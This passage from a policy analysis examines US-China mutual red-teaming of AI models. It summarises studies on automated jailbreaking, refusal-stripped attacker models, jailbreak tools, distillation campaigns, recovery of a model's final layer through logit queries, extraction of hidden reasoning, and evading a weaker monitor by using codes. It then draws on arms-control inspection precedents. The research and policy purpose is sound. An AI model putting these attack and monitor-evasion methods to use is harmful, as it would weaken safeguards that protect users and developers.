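All these figures are for released models, and American companies sometimes hold back their best. The newest estimate dates from July, and UK AISI warned that it couldn't predict whether Chinese models would match the recent jump in hacking ability made by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

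### Attacking a stronger model with a weaker one

The lag could matter a great deal if testers rely on their own AI models to carry out the attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings. They used 22 open-weight models as attackers, after training away their refusals with about 1,500 harmful examples. Each attacker used up to four published jailbreaking methods to try to get a target to fulfill 50 forbidden requests, with up to 25 tries per request. The researchers measured every model's general ability with the MMLU-Pro knowledge test.

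Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was stronger than the attacker. The curve they fitted is:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

S is the share of requests that the target answers. The ability gap, δ, is ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)), where a and t are the attacker's and target's scores. The curve gives these results:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
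|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% |
| 62% | 90% | 2% |

The last row roughly describes the study's best attacker against a leading model of 2025. The constants are medians across many targets, and individual targets vary widely. A version of the curve fitted only to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also predicted attack success fairly well against closed models from Google and OpenAI.

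The curve's prediction for China depends on how one measures the capability gap. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5 scored 90%. With that gap, the curve predicts that V3.1 would succeed on 27% of requests when attacking GPT-5, almost as many as an equally capable attacker would. The gap appears much larger in CAISI's combined scores for 2026, where GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. If that gap determined jailbreaking success, the curve would predict a rate of about 0.5%. Out of 50 requests, a 27% rate would give about 14 successes and a 0.5% rate would most likely give none. A null result from Chinese automated testers could then reflect the weakness of their attacker more than the strength of the American model.

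The second calculation is only an illustration, since Panfilov and colleagues did not fit their curve to CAISI's scores. Both calculations also extrapolate well beyond the study's attackers, none of which scored much above 62%. There is some reason to prefer the smaller handicap, because attack success in the study tracked scores on social-science subjects such as psychology more closely than scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because jailbreaking is a form of persuasion. China's lag on hacking and programming may therefore be a poor guide to how well its models can jailbreak others.

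The curve also fits some models badly. Four early Llama models resisted attackers much more capable than themselves, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually strict safety training. The four attack methods also couldn't reuse a trick from one request on the next, which a person would do. And the curve may not hold for attackers trained specifically to attack other models.

Researchers have since built attackers of that kind. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one, trained through self-play, that can test drafts of an attack on the target before submitting a final version. In its experiments against a GPT-5-series model, attackers succeeded more often when they had more computing power, whether they used it for separate tries or to improve one attack. An American company can train such an attacker against its own strongest model, while Chinese testers would have to train theirs mostly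 against weaker models. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones.

Chinese testers could easily get the basic tools. They can strip the refusals from Chinese open-weight models, as the researchers did. They wouldn't need a leading model to judge the replies, because the choice of judge barely changed the success rate with 25 tries per request. *AJAR* (2026), which adds another attack tool, lists several existing ones, including PyRIT, EasyJailbreak and OpenRT.

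### Testers who have never built a leading model

A country can test leading models without building them, as Britain has done. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026), Lee and Hedlin's commentary on US-China cooperation, cites Stanford's count of notable models released in 2025, with 59 from American developers and one from British developers. Yet UK AISI had examined more than 30 leading systems by late 2025 and had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested.

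The institute's evidence also suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack. It compared models' scores on graduate-level science questions with how well they withstood attacks from a public contest. Ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and how much effort companies put into safeguards seemed to matter much more. A capable model can be easier to attack if the attacker uses a code or language that the weaker model monitoring the conversation can't interpret.

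This seems to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found that a target's ability predicted its robustness well once they had set aside the four early Llama models. But people wrote the attacks in the contest, while Panfilov and colleagues used models that were often weaker than their targets. Their models also covered a much wider range of ability, which makes a trend easier to see. They forecast that human testers will lose ground too. By their curve, a human red-teamer with an assumed score of 89.8% would succeed on about 31% of requests against a model with the same score, but only 11% against one scoring 95%. That forecast hasn't yet come true for the best human teams, as UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows.

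A rival could hire experts and copy the institute's methods, but it couldn't copy the institute's relationship with American developers. They give the institute access to their models, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version.

### Budgets

Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at only $15 million and UK AISI's at nearly $90 million. The £360 million that The Indian Express reported for UK AISI presumably covers several years. If CAISI spent its whole budget on the 59 notable American models of 2025, it would have about $250,000 for each and nothing left for Chinese ones. Lee and Hedlin add that the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies seems to leave most safety testing to the companies, and that perhaps no government agency has enough computing power to run its own tests.

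China has no central body equivalent to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and some of the agencies that share the work of testing AI models lack the technical skill to assess advanced ones. Many of the people with the most experience work in private research institutes, which have no power to demand access to a company's strongest models. China would therefore have to assemble a testing team before it could send one abroad, and that team would have had little practice on the best Chinese models.

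Using the models is a small part of the cost of testing them. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for each attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to attack a simulated company network. The larger expense is the specialists who design such networks, write the attacks and check the results.

### Unequal access

American testers can download most leading Chinese models, while Chinese testers depend on the developers and the US government for access to the strongest American ones. Refusals by Chinese models also barely slow testers down. When UK AISI gave V4-Pro hacking tasks, it refused some, mostly those that involved working out how a program functions, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

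Chinese researchers have tested American models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but access restrictions fall mainly on the models the Chinese government would most want to examine, such as Mythos 5. In June 2026, while the export control order was in force, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

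American open-weight models are poor practice for testing stronger closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 158 for GPT-5.5, and a tester who broke gpt-oss-120b would learn little about how to break GPT-5.5.

The state that is behind has more to learn from testing its rival's models, but less access to them. American testers have already seen most of what a released Chinese model can do, because American models could do it months earlier.

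### Abilities the tester has never seen

A tester can recognise a safeguard failure without being as capable as the model. Someone has decided in advance which requests the model should refuse, and if it answers one usefully, the safeguard has failed. The tester may need a specialist to check whether the answer is correct.

Measuring an ability is harder, because the tester needs tasks difficult enough to reveal it. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics, so testers who used only that set would have concluded that the models were equal. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. Testers usually judge a task's difficulty by what people and familiar models can do, so a state whose own models are weaker is more likely to set tests that are too easy. Even UK AISI, with good access to the leading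 models, underestimated how soon one of them would break into its hardest simulated network.

The tester also has to know when the model has succeeded. This is easy in hacking, because the attack either gets into the computer or doesn't, but it can be very hard in biology. PhD-level biologists scored about 38% on the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions, and the best models now do up to 60% better. When a model knows more than the people marking its answers, they may not be able to tell a brilliant suggestion from a plausible mistake. The institute dealt with this partly by having some of the models' experimental instructions carried out in a laboratory. A rival could do the same, but it would take much longer than prompting, and the tested state might not let the most dangerous instructions leave the building.

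Getting a model to show an unfamiliar ability also takes practice. The institute says it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always build special software around them or give them as much computing power as they could use. A rival with an ordinary customer's account would probably underestimate them even more.

The problem would partly ease with time. If the lag is four to eight months, Chinese testers will soon have domestic models with abilities like those of today's American ones, and can learn how to bring those abilities out. By then, though, the American companies will have newer models. Developers' announcements can also help testers before domestic models catch up. After Anthropic reported that Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities, any foreign tester knew to look for that ability and roughly which tasks would show it.

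An ability is much harder to test for when its developer keeps it secret, which could happen in either country. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that the Chinese privately had very good models. If so, American testers would be looking for abilities they had never seen in models they couldn't download.

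## What would each side give away?

Testing a closed model would expose secrets on both sides. The tested state would risk giving its rival the model's abilities, details of its design, knowledge of what it can do, and a stock of attacks that work against it. The testing state would risk revealing its private tests, its methods, some knowledge of weapons, and what it fears. If the public can already use the model, a limited test would probably add little to what a rival can get in other ways. A test would give the rival much more if the state keeps the model to itself, and almost nothing new if the model is open-weight.

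### Copying a model's abilities

American companies complain most about distillation, which developers also use legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The prompts focused on reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek, for example, gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning behind them, which makes good training data for a reasoning model.

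Anthropic later made a larger accusation, telling senators in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Financial Express' *28.8 mn Claude interactions, 25,000 accounts*. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes distillation as the core of their strategy and says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on output from Claude Fable 5.

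None of the three accused companies had replied to the February claims when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot has since denied distilling K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*. China's commerce ministry argues that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Beijing had itself accused American companies in July of training on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

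Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and request records that it hasn't published in full. It also has an interest in the result, since it argues that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it supports. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said in July that the claim about K3 lacked evidence. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models copied, although it dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Still, several American companies have described similar traffic on their own systems. The case is weaker on how much the copying helped, because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much better a model became.

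### Would testers need as many messages as copiers?

Distillation campaigns vary widely in size. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent Google's Gemini over 100,000 requests. A smaller one targeted the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI sends to customers only in encrypted form. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to expose it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. On 30 September, OpenAI publicly blamed Moonshot for large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

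The table compares these campaigns with the red-teaming described earlier. Hughes and colleagues stopped working on a request once Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered it, so the total for their attack is an estimate from the curve fitted to their results.

| Activity | Purpose | Messages or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 | Red-teaming | About 12,000 |
| Requests for OpenAI's hidden reasoning, two days in July 2026 | Copying | 16,000 |
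| Campaign against Gemini | Copying | Over 100,000 |
| DeepSeek's use of Claude, according to Anthropic | Copying | Over 150,000 |
| Automated jailbreaking of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Red-teaming | About 460,000 |
| Moonshot's use of Claude, according to Anthropic | Copying | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba's use of Claude, according to Anthropic | Copying | Over 28.8 million |

Red-teamers can send more messages than a small distillation campaign, but most of the replies are useless for copying the model. In the attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only about 124 of the 460,000 replies would have been harmful answers (78% of 159 requests), and most of the rest would have been refusals.

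Tests of ability give away more per message because their transcripts show a strong model working through hard problems. UK AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, produce 350 such transcripts. If each attempt took 100 exchanges, that would be 35,000 exchanges about hacking, nearly a quarter of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Testers looking for deception would also want to read the model's private reasoning, which people copying a model value most.

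How much the leak matters also depends on what the rival can already get. If Anthropic's figures are right, a testing team that sent Claude a million messages would add about 3% to what Alibaba alone collected in six weeks. A leak from a restricted model would matter more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. A Chinese team with legitimate access to Mythos 5 would therefore collect outputs that its country's companies have barely been able to sample.

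Defences against copying can also distort test results. The American agencies advise companies to alter their replies subtly when they suspect distillation. Companies can also move suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts from coordinated accounts, and automated jailbreaking looks much the same. A Chinese team testing an American model through ordinary accounts could therefore receive deliberately weakened answers and underreport the model's abilities. A formal agreement would have to exempt the testers from these defences, which would leave the tested state unprotected against copying by those testers.

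### Facts about the design

A model's replies can also reveal how its developer built it. The best-known demonstration is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a large matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W × h

The list of scores, z, may be tens of thousands of numbers long, but every such list is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. Attackers who collect more than d lists can calculate how many are linearly independent. That number is d, the model's width, which gives a fair idea of its size. Further arithmetic on the same lists gives W, apart from an ambiguity that the scores can't resolve.

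OpenAI's service showed scores for only a few tokens at a time, but it let customers boost chosen tokens, so the researchers could piece together the whole list. They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, finding widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block or limit the attack.

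The rest of each model stayed secret, and the final layer alone is not enough to run a copy. The attack needed numerical scores and millions of very short queries, so limiting either would have stopped it. But output probabilities are among the most useful things a red-teamer can have, and a state that offered them to a rival would have to assume the rival would also use them to study the model's design.

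Hidden reasoning has leaked in a similar way. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers working on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google passed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The method stopped working after they reported it. In both cases the people who found the leak told the companies, but a rival's testers might not.

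### Dangerous abilities and working attacks

A successful test of a dangerous ability can give the tester the harmful output. Whenever a model gained full control of its target in ExploitBench, it produced working attack software, though only for flaws that were already public. If a rival tested a model's skill at finding unknown flaws, its experts could go home with attacks on software that the tested state's own ministries and companies use.

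The rival also learns what the model can do, which may alarm it or help it choose what to build next. Finding that the model is weaker than expected helps the rival too, because the tested state can no longer bluff about the model's abilities.

A test could also give the rival working jailbreaks and hijacking attacks. The owner of a closed model can see the successful prompts on its servers and fix the weakness, so the rival's advantage may be short-lived. However, attacks that beat a strong model often work on others too, so an agreement covering one company's model could help the rival attack the models of companies that never consented to a test.

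### What the testers give away

Everything the testers type into a closed model passes through its owner's computers. A contract can forbid the owner from keeping it, but the testers couldn't check whether the owner complied.

Private test questions, such as CAISI's PortBench tasks, lose their value once a developer can train on them. If 30% of the PortBench tasks leaked, a model that solves 44% of unseen tasks, as DeepSeek V4 did, would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.44, or 61%, after being trained to solve all the leaked tasks. It would appear to have caught up with Opus 4.6, which scored 60%. The testers would need new tasks for the next model, and good ones take specialists a long time to write.

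Questions about weapons can disclose secrets even without the answers. A specialist who asks how to overcome a particular obstacle confirms that the obstacle matters, and 200 such questions outline what the testing state's weapons experts consider difficult. After decades of weapons research, the United States and China may have few such secrets from each other, but company engineers who read the prompts may not already know them. Similarly, Bucknall and colleagues point out that a realistic assessment of the threat AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

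Testers also reveal how they get the most out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and is now part of some models' standing instructions. A government team that demonstrated a better way to run hacking agents would improve the rival's agents. A scored test of a dangerous ability can also give the rival a way to measure its progress.

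The testers would also reveal information through the tests they chose. If Chinese experts spent most of their time checking whether an American model would sabotage power stations, American officials would learn that Beijing was worried about that kind of attack, and might also learn which attacks it hadn't thought of.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

The UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s show how such leaks can damage an inspection system. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid documents and equipment, partly with the help of the organisations that guarded President Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts, information and equipment, including American U-2 spy planes, from governments. From 1996 its inspectors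 secretly recorded Iraqi security forces' radio traffic to work out how Iraq was hiding things.

Those recordings could help find Saddam as well as weapons. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used the UNSCOM operation to gather intelligence for itself. In March the Post reported that American agencies had also hidden their own listening equipment in the UN's monitoring system without UNSCOM's knowledge. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, whose targets included the forces that protected Saddam.

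Leaks were only part of why UNSCOM failed. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years and stopped cooperating with them before the newspaper stories appeared. It also tried to learn in advance where they would go, so information leaked in both directions. But the stories bore out Iraq's long-standing accusation of spying and made UNSCOM much harder to defend in the Security Council, which replaced it in December 1999. No UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq again until November 2002, so for four years governments that suspected Iraq still had its chemical stockpile had no inspectors there to check. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search concluded that Iraq had destroyed the stockpile in 1991.

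Rival red-teamers would find it hard to separate testing from spying, since a flaw that lets them hijack an AI agent would also give them a way into any ministry that uses it. The people best able to find such flaws often work for or with intelligence agencies, so each side would have good reason to suspect the other's team.

### Which safety work can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of joint safety work by whether each would advance dangerous AI in general, help one rival catch up with the other, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

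Bucknall and colleagues consider two kinds of cooperation less difficult. One is research on ways to verify claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used, because a check can be limited to confirming what both sides have already been told. The other is writing common procedures, such as those for reporting accidents, because this mostly records shared knowledge. Both still carry some risk. A partner could plant a weakness in a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance, though Bucknall and colleagues think developing the tool in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would make this harder. States also push for standards that favour their own companies.

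Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A jointly owned computing cluster could train dangerous models as well as safe ones. Evaluations can expose private techniques and weapons knowledge, and joint testing may require privileged access to the models. Bucknall and colleagues still suggest joint work on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, and they see limited risk in writing test questions together.

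Letting a rival test a model for weapons or hacking abilities would combine most of the risks they identify. The tests they consider safest to share are also the least useful to a government worried about an attack. Such a government would learn little from hearing that a rival's chatbot is politically neutral.

### Is the confidence worth the price?

Arms negotiators faced a similar choice in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that neither number came from a scientific calculation. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and inspections could be used for spying as well as reassurance. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

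Daley, who writes about monitoring the computers that train AI, warns of a loop in which fear of spying makes a state restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of an agreement use that doubt to demand more access. The testing budget worked out earlier shows how this could happen with red-teaming. If the first ten expert hours find no universal jailbreak, the estimated chance that one exists falls from 0.40 to 0.33. The 900 hours after the first hundred, if also unsuccessful, lower it from 0.27 to 0.17. Each of the first ten hours lowers the estimate about 60 times as much, on average, as each of those 900. If every hour exposes about the same amount of sensitive information, the tested state will want to stop early, when the rival still puts the chance of a universal jailbreak at one in three.

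The risks and benefits also fall on different states. The testing state gains most of the confidence, and the tested state benefits only if its rival's suspicion was hurting it, for example by driving away customers or speeding up an arms race. Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI has little reason to accept even limited monitoring. The United States, which is ahead, would therefore have the most to lose by opening its closed models and the least to gain from reassuring China.

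For closed models already on sale, a test of safeguards would probably be worth what it gives away. The developer can repair the flaws that testers find, and the model's replies add little to what anyone trying to copy it can already collect. Tests of hacking or biological abilities on unreleased models would give away far more, because the replies would be new to the rival and dangerous in themselves. Defence ministries fear those models most, but under present conditions neither government is likely to think the confidence gained from testing them is worth that loss.

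The balance is very different for open-weight models, which testers can examine on their own computers.

| What could leak | Closed model, tested through its owner's service | Open-weight model, tested at home |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Each useful reply helps the rival copy them | The developer has already given them away |
| Design of the model | Replies and scores give clues | Anyone can read it from the files |
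| Working attacks | The owner can see them and repair the flaw | The owner sees nothing unless the testers report it |
| Test questions and methods | The owner can read them | They stay with the testers |
| What the testers fear | The owner can infer it from the prompts | It shows only in what they publish |

Testing an open-weight model reveals little that the tested state didn't already give away by releasing the weights. The exception is working attacks, since nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded. The testers keep their secrets until they publish their results, and then they have to choose between protecting their tests and letting others check the results.

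The United States has had this cheaper form of testing almost to itself. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that the hacking abilities of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 rivalled those of Mythos. If that is right, American testers can now study at home an ability that Washington keeps from Chinese testers. Beijing could end that advantage by telling its developers to stop publishing their strongest models.

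## Could arms-control inspection rules limit what is given away?

Arms inspectors work under rules that let them check a site without learning everything about it, and some of those rules would suit AI testing. These rules would work best for narrow yes-or-no questions and less well for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers need to read the model's replies. They also can't stop a state from showing testers one model and using another.

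The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects stockpiles and factories that member states have declared. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state can then use managed access, which lets it hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must still address the suspicion that prompted the inspection.

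### A challenge inspection, step by step

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, provides the right to a challenge inspection. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, gives the procedure. Both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It has to describe its suspicion and the information behind it. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all council members (31 votes) decide that it is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

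The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. Most of the other deadlines run from the team's arrival at the airport or other point of entry.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after arrival | The inspected state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | It accepts the perimeter that the accuser drew, or proposes another |
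| 36 hours after arrival | It brings the team to the perimeter |
| 72 hours after the team reaches the site | If the two sides still disagree, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final |
| 108 hours after arrival | The team gets access inside the perimeter that the accuser drew |
| 84 hours of inspection | The team stops, unless the inspected state agrees to more time |

An alternative perimeter must contain all of the original one, so the inspected state can keep the team further away for a while but can't exclude any building. While the two sides negotiate, the team watches the exits. It can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. It may not search people leaving the site or their private cars.

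Once inside, the team must start with the least intrusive methods. Under Part X, the inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment with shrouds and log off its computers. It can insist that the team analyse samples only for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products, so that a sample doesn't give away an unrelated industrial process. It can also require random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number of buildings and see only those. For example, if three of a site's 20 buildings hold something forbidden and the inspectors may enter any five, they have a 60% chance of picking at least one of them.

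A state that hides something from inspectors must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty forbids the state to use managed access to conceal a violation, and the inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

The accuser may send one observer, who can advise the team, follow its findings and stay in touch with the accuser's embassy. The inspected state can turn the observer away, but the final report records the refusal, along with an assessment of how much access the team got. A state can therefore protect almost any single secret, but every government in the treaty will see how much it held back.

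Practice inspections suggest that this works reasonably well on real sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises what British officials learned from trials at their own government's facilities. They concluded that owners can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when the hosts seemed too helpful.

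### Why no state has asked for one

Governments have never used challenge inspections in earnest. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a paper for a UN conference, counts 4,891 routine industry inspections up to August 2025 and no requests for a challenge inspection.

A dispute over Sudan in 2026 could have produced the first challenge inspection. In July the United States told the OPCW that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). Sudan's military-backed government denies the accusation. By late November, member states had taken the milder step of asking for clarification, and the OPCW's Director-General was disappointed by how little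 detail she had received, The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain was still asking Sudan to investigate itself, although Washington had already rejected a domestic inquiry as a substitute for inspection. None of these accounts mentions a request for a challenge inspection.

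Governments and analysts give several reasons why states avoid requesting challenge inspections. The U.S. State Department (2024) calls such an inspection an escalation and prefers to try diplomacy first. Tucker lists politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. When he wrote, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but no state had requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, asked why the United States bombed Syrian sites in 2018 instead of requesting one.

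According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), member states have preferred to ask for special missions rather than challenge inspections, and the OPCW has sent such missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The same paper lists practical obstacles to challenge inspections. For instance, 51 member states had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country.

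A right to red-team a rival's model on suspicion might go unused for similar reasons. The accuser would have to reveal some of what its spies knew, and its own models would probably be tested next. Regular tests on an agreed schedule don't imply an accusation, which may be why the OPCW has been able to carry out thousands of routine inspections.

### When rivals sent their own experts

Challenge inspections show how to protect secrets but not how rivals' own experts would behave, because Part X bars citizens of the accusing and inspected states from the inspection team. Argentina and Brazil do inspect each other's nuclear plants, but two cases involving the Cold War powers are closer to the relationship between Washington and Beijing.

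In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could tell from abroad how large a Soviet test was. The Americans preferred to measure a test with a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the size of the explosion can be calculated from how fast the cable shortens. Soviet officials preferred to measure the shaking of the ground at a distance. On 17 August a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

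The experiment helped negotiators finish a new verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. The protocol's protections against spying would suit AI testers. The visitors bring two identical sets of equipment, and the hosts choose which set the visitors will use and examine the other. The hosts can also insist on devices that block any cable signals that might show how the bomb works.

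Visits to biological sites went much worse. In January 1991 an American and British team toured four Soviet laboratories, after a defector described a secret weapons programme. At one, a worker told the British scientist David Kelly that his group was handling smallpox, but the hosts then denied it. Soviet experts toured American sites that December. One of the team's leaders, Kanatjan Alibekov, later moved to the United States and wrote that he had seen no sign of an American weapons programme, but that Soviet officials wanted a report with the opposite conclusion.

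In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, and Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their non-military biological sites to each other. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and record on tape, within limits that protected commercial secrets. The three governments exchanged visits in 1993 and 1994, and then the process stalled.

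The three governments had planned to extend the visits to military sites but never agreed on the terms. American and British officials saw the visits as a chance for Russia to prove that it had ended an illegal programme. Russian officials insisted on equal scrutiny and chose to visit sites that included plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. No referee had the power to decide whether an explanation was good enough. The talks had petered out by about 1996, with Russia's military laboratories still closed to visitors.

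Both sides could measure the size of an explosion, which is a single number. The biological teams were trying to find out what a laboratory was for. Daley, drawing on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the building around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. AI testing could resemble either kind of inspection. Checking whether a model can complete a fixed list of tasks is like measuring an explosion, while finding out what a state plans to do with the model is like finding out what a laboratory is for.

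### What the rules would look like in an AI test

Each of the main inspection measures has a rough equivalent.

| Chemical inspection | AI test | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts and a fixed perimeter | Testers work in a supervised room, on the host's machines | The weights and other files |
| 84-hour limit | Limits on hours and queries | The model's abilities, which the rival might copy |
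| Shrouds over equipment | Sealed hardware that runs the model without showing its weights | The weights, and the testers' questions |
| Samples analysed only for listed chemicals | A filter that shows testers only agreed results | Dangerous or commercially valuable replies |
| Random selective access | Questions drawn at random from a larger set | The questions that are not drawn |

Companies have let foreign governments examine secret software in supervised rooms for years. In 2003 Microsoft began letting governments, including those of China and Russia, study Windows source code. In 2010 the Chinese firm Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where company employees with British security clearance search its products for weaknesses on behalf of the British government. No government has publicly given a rival's experts a closed AI model to attack in such a room.

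**Time limits.** In 84 hours, ten experts working eight hours a day could put in about 280 expert hours. Under the assumptions of the earlier testing budget, they would have a 55% chance of finding a universal jailbreak if one existed. Finding nothing would lower the probability that one exists from 0.40 to 0.23, or to 0.18 if they worked in shifts around the clock.

**Sealed hardware.** Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this feature, known as a trusted execution environment, for tests between states. A test could go as follows:

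1. Both sides read the testing software and agree on it.
2. The tested state encrypts its model and the testers encrypt their questions.
3. The hardware issues a signed statement of which software it has loaded.
4. Each side checks the statement and releases its key only if the software is the agreed version.
5. The software runs the questions, gives out the agreed results and deletes everything else.

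Tests can be set up so that the tested state never sees the questions and the testers never see the weights. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, so it showed that the procedure works but not that it can protect anything valuable.

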